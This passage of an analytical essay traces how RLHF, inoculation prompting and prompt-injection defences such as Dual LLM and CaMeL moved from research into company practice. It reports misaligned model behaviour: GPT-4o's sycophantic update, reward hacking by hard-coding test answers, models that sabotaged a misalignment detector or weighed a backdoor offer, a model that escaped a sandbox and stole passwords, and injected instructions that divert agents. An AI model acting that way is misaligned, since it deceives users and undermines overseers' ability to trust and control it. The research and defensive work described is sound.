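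The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, where the essays first appeared. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on human oversight. The programme's money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk later co-founded OpenAI, in December 2015. Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

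RLHF is therefore only partly an outside idea. Academics had developed the basic technique, and Christiano had worked out much of the safety argument before joining a company. But employees of OpenAI and DeepMind built the version that worked on harder problems, and OpenAI staff put it into a product. In 2017 OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell. Its staff were already working on the proposal when it became commercial, so no outsider had to persuade a reluctant developer to adopt it.

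### How the method works

Training a language model usually starts with imitation. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model to produce similar ones. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number, called its reward.

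The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects rewards to choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1/(1 + e^−1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A 82 per cent of the time. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

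Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In this example, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if the person chooses B. Choosing B therefore leads to a much larger correction.

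In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For an answer y to a prompt x, training aims to increase

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

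### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed agents trained by the standard method because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

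The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25, so human feedback had become affordable. An early warning came from an experiment in which the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely, because the reward model had captured only part of what people wanted.

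Staff at both companies extended the work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, made learned rewards the basis of a research plan for getting AI agents to follow their users' intentions. OpenAI applied the method to summarising text and then to its general language model, GPT-3. Leike had by then moved to OpenAI and helped lead that project.

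*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, mostly in response to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The data covered about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The comparisons measured how well the answers suited typical requests,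 so they don't show that the small model knew more than the large one.

These results explain RLHF's commercial appeal. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. With less than 2 per cent of the original computing, OpenAI got a model that customers could instruct in ordinary language. In Rogers's terms, RLHF had a clear relative advantage, and it was highly compatible because engineers could apply it to a model they had already trained.

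Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They warned that companies might not use a method if this loss was large. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the last stage of training removed most of the loss.

In January 2022 InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's service for software developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product, although customers had been testing such models for more than a year. A footnote adds that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method, so they did not exactly match the models in the published experiment. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described the same training methods as InstructGPT's,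 plus conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant.

The method also spread as people changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, already knew RLHF when they and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

### A cheaper method from Stanford

RLHF is awkward to run because it requires a separate reward model and the language model has to keep writing new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids both. The Stanford researchers kept RLHF's goal of earning a high reward without moving far from the starting model. They showed that if a model achieves this goal perfectly, the reward it was trained on can be calculated from the model itself. The reward for an answer equals β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt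 share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards.

Engineers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has so far doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 ln 2 − 0.5 ln 0.5, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a 67 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If people chose A, training adjusts the language model directly to increase that chance.

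Rafailov and colleagues tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and matched or beat it on summaries and short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. Companies soon used it on larger models, including a chat model from the French developer Mistral AI in December 2023 and Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. Meta reported that DPO needed less computing than PPO.

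Companies adopted DPO without having to hire its inventors. They already had preference data and engineers who understood RLHF, so they could judge the paper and test the method in their existing systems. They also didn't have to change their goals, since DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF with less computation. An academic proposal that made training slower or models less popular would have been a harder test of outside influence.

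### The flattering GPT-4o update

Commercial use changed whose approval counted and how much thought went into it. In his essay, Christiano imagined an overseer who might spend hours on a judgement. InstructGPT's contractors compared answers as paid work. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model was wordy partly because its trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked more thorough.

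OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on a much quicker kind of judgement, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

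Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In an early statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed the update on too much focus on "short-term feedback".

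OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. This resembles decoupling, because OpenAI had a written rule and its staff had discussed the risk, but neither had led to a test that could stop a launch. The withdrawal is better evidence of adoption in practice, because OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

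OpenAI's account also shows that by 2025 its training had moved beyond the original three stages, combining rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and users' approval. In 2026 frontier developers still use human feedback as a source of reward, along with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and ratings from other AI models. They generally don't publish the weight they give each source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human raters.

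### Whether adoption made AI safer

The immediate benefits are easiest to see in InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better without that request and was more toxic when asked for toxic output. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The method made models better at doing what people asked, which improves safety only when requests are harmless or the model has also learned to refuse harmful ones.

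Critics within the AI safety community argue that RLHF mainly sped up commercial AI. In their view, it was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models that had attracted far less attention, and ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano has replied that a free and simple chat interface mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have had nearly the same effect. The InstructGPT results partly support the critics on the second point. In about 73 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the model trained with the full method to one of the same size trained only on examples. But paid raters' preferences are weak evidence of how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot.

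Christiano also argues that companies would eventually have developed RLHF for commercial reasons. If so, safety researchers are less responsible for both the acceleration and the benefits. He answers that developing it earlier still helped, because researchers could start sooner on problems that simple human feedback cannot solve. One proposal that builds on RLHF is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. Critics worry that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad to a rater while subtler faults remain.

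That disagreement matters most for the systems Christiano originally had in mind, whose work people might be unable to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that improving current models did not directly address the problems of aligning superhuman ones. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was much easier to detect, since anyone could recognise it after a few conversations, but OpenAI still missed it until after the launch.

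## From a finding about fine-tuning to a change in how Claude is trained

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called inoculation prompting, which has a clearer outside origin than RLHF. In February 2025, researchers outside the frontier developers published a surprising result about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. By late November, Anthropic had said it was already using inoculation prompting as a remedy in Claude's training. People paid by Anthropic had also helped develop the method, so outside influence is hard to separate from the company's own research.

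### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and seven colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced worse behaviour elsewhere.

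Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to similar requests did not become misaligned. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes showed no misalignment on the original tests either, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. It seemed to matter whether the model was harming an unsuspecting user or doing what the user had asked.

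### OpenAI's explanation

The finding directly concerned OpenAI, which sells a service for fine-tuning its models. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the result and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent towards humans or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

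To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match concepts a person can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened these to see how the model's behaviour changed. One they labelled a "toxic persona" had the most influence. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

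These results suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate malicious characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made it more likely to act like one. Researchers at the University of Bonn later found support for this account in four models with public weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

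Wang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that the insecure code had caused, at least on their tests. When they trained a model on real coding tasks that it had solved by cheating, they saw no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Any company that trains models to write software could face the same problem.

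### How inoculation prompting works

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and checks each one with a few automatic tests. The model can pass by writing the expected answers directly into the program, without solving the problem. If the developer rewards such programs, the model learns to cheat.

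Engineers could write better tests, but this is expensive, and a capable model may find gaps in those too. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions and leaves the tests and answers as they are. Engineers add a sentence to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, such as an instruction to write code that passes only the given test, and then train as usual. When customers use the finished model, the sentence is absent, and the model cheats much less than it would have after ordinary training.

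The method seems to work because training changes a model most when the training answers are unlike what it would have produced. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, the penalty for each answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. When a model gives a cheating program a probability of 0.01 under a normal prompt, the penalty is about 4.6, and training has to change the model a good deal. Adding a request to cheat to the prompt might raise the probability to 0.5, which lowers the penalty to about 0.7. Training then puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general, and the model can still learn things the request does not cover, such as correct Python syntax.

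In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

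The prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. To prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, Tan and colleagues tried a prompt describing a model whose code often contained subtle errors. It worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, compared how strongly different prompts produced the unwanted behaviour before training with how well they prevented it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the prompts produced no cheating before training, probably because the model had never learned to follow instructions, yet some of them still worked. The explanation based on probabilities is therefore incomplete.

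### The October 2025 papers

Tan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models kept the narrow habit they had learned, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it, but the habit spread much less to other subjects.

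Wichers and colleagues focused on whether a model could still learn useful skills. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that all cheated. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They also reduced flattery in a maths task, reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and abuse in replies to Reddit posts. Tiny changes in wording could affect the results. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

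Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning, whereas reward hacking is mainly a problem in reinforcement learning. A related paper by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, published the same month, tested a version for reinforcement learning. Azarbal was also one of Wichers's co-authors.

The two teams had different relationships with the companies. Tan was at University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit where the team did the work. Other members came from the nonprofit, McGill University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation funded the research. Tan and a colleague, Niels Warncke, had also helped discover emergent misalignment, so they worked on both the problem and a remedy.

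The two lead authors, Wichers and Ebtekar, were Anthropic Fellows, and the team did the research within Anthropic's fellowship programme. Of the other nine authors, five were scholars in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers; two worked for Anthropic; one worked for Redwood Research; and one worked for Constellation, a research centre. Three of the MATS scholars built the first proof of concept. Most of the team were not Anthropic employees, but Anthropic paid Wichers and Ebtekar, and its staff supervised the project.

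### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

On 21 November 2025 Anthropic released a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. Its 21 authors included contributors from Redwood Research, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. They gave a model hints about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments, which made the experiment much closer to commercial training than those in the October papers.

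The model learned to cheat, and it began to deceive people and sabotage safety work without being trained to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In another test, a hacking group offered to free the model from its restrictions if it installed a backdoor in a computer system. The model refused, but in its written reasoning it treated the offer as an opportunity and the risk of discovery as the main objection.

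After RLHF, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports. Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, worked better. Misalignment fell dramatically, and IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that its blatant forms almost completely disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made misalignment much worse, plausibly because a model rewarded for cheating after a warning also learns to disobey.

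Anthropic said it already used the method in training Claude, as a backstop in case some reward hacking went undetected. This is some evidence of adoption, since the company described a specific change to how it trains its models, but outsiders cannot confirm it because they cannot see Anthropic's training prompts. The published experiment measured the effect on a research model, so it doesn't show how much safer the method has made the Claude models that customers use.

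### From finding to use in nine months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Betley's group publishes the finding on emergent misalignment |
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduce it and identify internal features behind it |
| 6 October 2025 | Wichers and colleagues post their paper; Tan and colleagues publish theirs the same month |
| 16 October 2025 | Anthropic presents the work of Wichers and colleagues on its research blog |
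| 21 November 2025 | Anthropic releases its reward-hacking study and says it already uses the method for Claude |

Less than seven weeks after the first October paper, Anthropic announced that it was already using the method. The date it started doing so is not public and may be earlier than the papers.

The method required little work from the company. It needs no new data, no different training objective and no change to the model's internal workings. Engineers can try it on a small model, and if it fails they can delete the sentence. In Rogers's terms, it has high trialability. Wichers and colleagues also found no significant loss of skill when they applied the method to data without cheating, although it made a model trained on Reddit posts worse at following instructions.

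The change also suited the company's interests. No product team had to give up a feature or delay a launch, and Anthropic could keep using training environments that were useful but imperfect. Reward hacking is also a commercial problem, since customers have little use for software that only appears to work.

Inoculation prompting takes little effort, but it limits the consequences of reward hacking without stopping the hacking itself. Anthropic staff made this point in 2026 after training a model on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model escaped from its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain the answers. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model seemed aligned when there was no clear reward to pursue, so ordinary tests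 could easily miss its misbehaviour. One of the researchers concluded that companies must look for weaknesses in their training environments, monitor training closely, and use techniques such as inoculation prompting for the cheating that gets through.

### Whether Anthropic needed the outsiders

Anthropic might have developed inoculation prompting without any independent researchers. The company's staff say they had long worried that cheating in training could teach a model to seek reward by any means. Betley's group had also adapted its insecure code from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so Anthropic's research had influenced theirs too. In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, published a method called preventative steering. It achieves something similar to inoculation prompting by pushing a model's internal activity towards a bad trait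 during training.

Anthropic would very probably have had the method even if Tan and colleagues had never published. The strongest evidence is that the two October teams were already working separately on the same technique. They explain in their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, that they discovered the overlap too late to merge the projects, so they agreed on a name and released their papers together. Tan's group had proposed the name, and Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic employees who advised Wichers, had commented on Tan's work. These contacts make it harder to say who influenced whom.

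The original finding came from Betley's group, which showed that a narrow fault could spread and, through its educational control, that a change of context could prevent this. Both October papers cite that control as an early instance of the effect, and Anthropic's November study uses the outsiders' term, emergent misalignment, for its own results. Anthropic could have discovered the problem itself, especially as reward hacking became more common, but there is no sign that it had before February 2025. The outsiders probably contributed most by identifying the problem and making it easy to study.

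The fellowship helped the research get into use sooner. RLHF had spread partly through hiring, but a fellowship lets a company work with a researcher without offering a permanent job. Anthropic's employees supervised the experiments, so they understood the method and knew how reliable the results were by the time the paper appeared. No outsider had to find a supporter inside the company, something many of the AI ethics staff in earlier interview studies had struggled to do.

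This channel probably favours some ideas over others. A company chooses its fellows and provides their mentors, so it has considerable influence over their research. Inoculation prompting suited such a programme because it solved a problem that Anthropic already had. A fellow who proposed that companies stop training models above a certain size would be less likely to find a mentor, and would have less freedom to press for the idea while depending on the company for a stipend. Papers from these programmes are therefore weaker evidence of outside influence than their authors' job titles suggest.

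### Limits found in 2026

Some of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment later found that common remedies can hide it. Dubiński and colleagues, who included Betley, Tan and Evans, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual tests, but 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they told it to format them as Python strings, which resembled the code it had seen in training. Later training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples didn't fully solve the problem either, which casts doubt on the easy repair that OpenAI had reported.

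Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Sentences resembling the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could trigger bad behaviour in a model they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code. The educational control was also less reassuring than it first appeared, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when a prompt mentioned education.

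Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether this applied to Claude. They could not inspect Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so they imitated two of its likely features. They trained a model on answers it had written itself and, separately, on answers that included written reasoning. Each change reduced the hidden misalignment but did not eliminate it. Because the experiments were small and used supervised fine-tuning, they show a risk that Anthropic should test for but do not establish that Claude has the problem.

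Complicated cheating is harder to inoculate against. In January 2026 one of Tan's co-authors reported in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that simple instructions failed on a dataset of more realistic reward hacks, in which the code looked like an honest attempt. The only prompt that worked was one that closely followed the long instructions used to create the dataset. Developers rarely have such a precise description of a fault they are trying to prevent. Safety training can also interfere, because a model may refuse the request to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to produce the intended bad behaviour, possibly for this reason.

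Researchers have proposed several improvements. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk criticise adding one instruction to every example, which can leave hidden triggers and weaken the skills a developer wants. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a specially trained label that users cannot reproduce by typing ordinary words. This reduced accidental triggering in several tests but failed in two, including one on flattery. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method and found that merely mentioning a "quarantine" raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

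Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has publicly said it uses inoculation prompting. Others may use it without saying so, since a sentence added during training leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Customers and rivals therefore cannot easily tell which companies use it, which limits peer pressure to adopt it.

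## Defences against prompt injection and the cost of redesigning a system

To adopt inoculation prompting, Anthropic only had to add a sentence to some of its training prompts. The strongest known defence against prompt injection takes much more work, because a company has to change which parts of an AI agent can read outside text and which can act. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a user. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats something in a web page, an email or other outside text as an instruction.

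Simon Willison, an independent software developer, named prompt injection in 2022 and outlined a redesign in 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich improved the design in 2025. By late 2026 several companies had put parts of it into their products, but the fullest version any had released was an experimental option for developers.

### Why language models are vulnerable

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, could follow an instruction inside the sentence instead. A day later Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). *The Economist* has since credited others with coining the term independently, in an article that Willison quotes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

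Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. If that text contains a command, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped that AI companies could offer a similar separation, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with existing language models. A model receives the user's request and any outside text as one continuous sequence, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the outside text.

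Prompt injection may embarrass a chatbot's owner, but it could cause an agent with access to someone's inbox to forward private messages to a stranger.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two large language models (LLMs) and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never processes untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. The controller stores the text and refers to it by labels such as $VAR1.

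Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and, when the privileged model tells it to, displays $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot delete anything.

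Willison allowed one exception, for answers from a fixed list such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller can show these to the privileged model because it can check that they contain nothing else.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. He was also sceptical of the usual alternative, in which the user approves every action, because he expected people to start clicking "OK" without looking.

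### CaMeL

Two years later, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern and proposed a remedy in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The paper credits Willison's pattern as a significant step forward and builds on it. Willison explained the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), using the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can tamper with the notes might get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model never sees the address, so it would send the document to the wrong person.

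The remedy, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), keeps both models and tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it in four steps.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
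2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and records that its contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule that messages may go only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

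Nothing in the email can add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the email. A malicious email can still supply a false address, so the rule in the last step is necessary. The interpreter's records, called capabilities, can also specify who may read a piece of data, so a rule could stop the agent from sending a salary file outside the personnel department.

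The interpreter's checks are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision, and persuasive wording cannot change it. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. In the version of the paper that Willison quoted, they wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. A benchmark can include only attacks that someone has thought of, so the design is better evidence of security than the test result.

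Debenedetti and colleagues did not consider prompt injection fully solved. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who face too many approval requests may approve everything. Separation also cannot stop a malicious email from distorting its own summary. The design also handles some ordinary requests badly. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", no model can plan the task without reading the email.

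### What each defence requires of a company

Companies can also train a model to resist malicious instructions or add a filter that looks for them. These defences need much less change to an existing product.

| Defence | What the company has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist | Include attacks in the model's training | Makes success less likely but guarantees nothing |
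| Add a filter | Run a detector on incoming text or on proposed actions | Can miss new or well-disguised attacks |
| Redesign the agent | Keep untrusted text away from planning, label data and set rules for tools | Blocks or interrupts some legitimate tasks |

Frontier developers already train their models, and making a model more resistant benefits every product that uses it. A filter is easy to try out and remove, whereas a redesign affects every tool the agent uses. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the work needed to connect a new set of tools to the company's experimental labelling software. For each tool, a developer must define the format of its results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and choose or write a security rule.

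Willison's main objection to training and filters is that attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher if the attacker studies the filter and targets its weaknesses, or lower if the company notices the early attempts and shuts the attacker out. A deterministic rule removes this element of chance for the actions it covers, if the rule is correct and nobody finds a way round it.

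### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most people who use agents cannot redesign them, but they can choose which tools to connect. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warned them that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison has argued that outside communication is usually the easiest to restrict, because an agent that can't see private data or read new material is far less useful.

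In October 2025 Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) acknowledges Willison's trifecta as an inspiration, along with a similarly named policy from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
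- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

Meta's rule requires supervision, such as human approval, for any agent that needs all three. It covers more than theft, since it counts deleting a file or making a payment as changing something.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, can see the whole inbox and sends replies. To satisfy the rule, its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. Each choice makes the assistant less convenient. Meta also concedes that some uses in high demand would be hard to fit within the rule, such as an agent that works in the background and cannot keep stopping for approval.

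Engineers can check an agent's design against the rule before they build it. But Meta illustrated the rule with hypothetical agents and did not report whether its own products follow it, so the publication is evidence only that Meta adopted the rule as written guidance.

### What Google and Microsoft released

Google is a useful test of what limits adoption because its own researchers helped create CaMeL. The company had the expertise to understand the idea and reason to trust its source. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team described the User Alignment Critic, a new safeguard for the browser's agent. This separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Parker wrote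 that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL had partly inspired the design.

Google changed the central feature of Willison's idea. His privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, but Chrome's planning model reads web pages, and only the critic, the model that checks its plans, is isolated. This lets the agent change its plan in response to what it finds on a page, as a shopping or research task often requires. Google gave up the strong guarantee, however, because the critic is a language model and can misjudge an action.

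Google combined the critic with firmer limits. Chrome's agent must ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Google also designed a system to restrict which sites the agent can read and which it can act on, but at first released a simpler version that did not track read-only sites separately. According to Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026), Chrome's agent still used the critic in August 2026, along with limits on sites and human approval for high-stakes actions.

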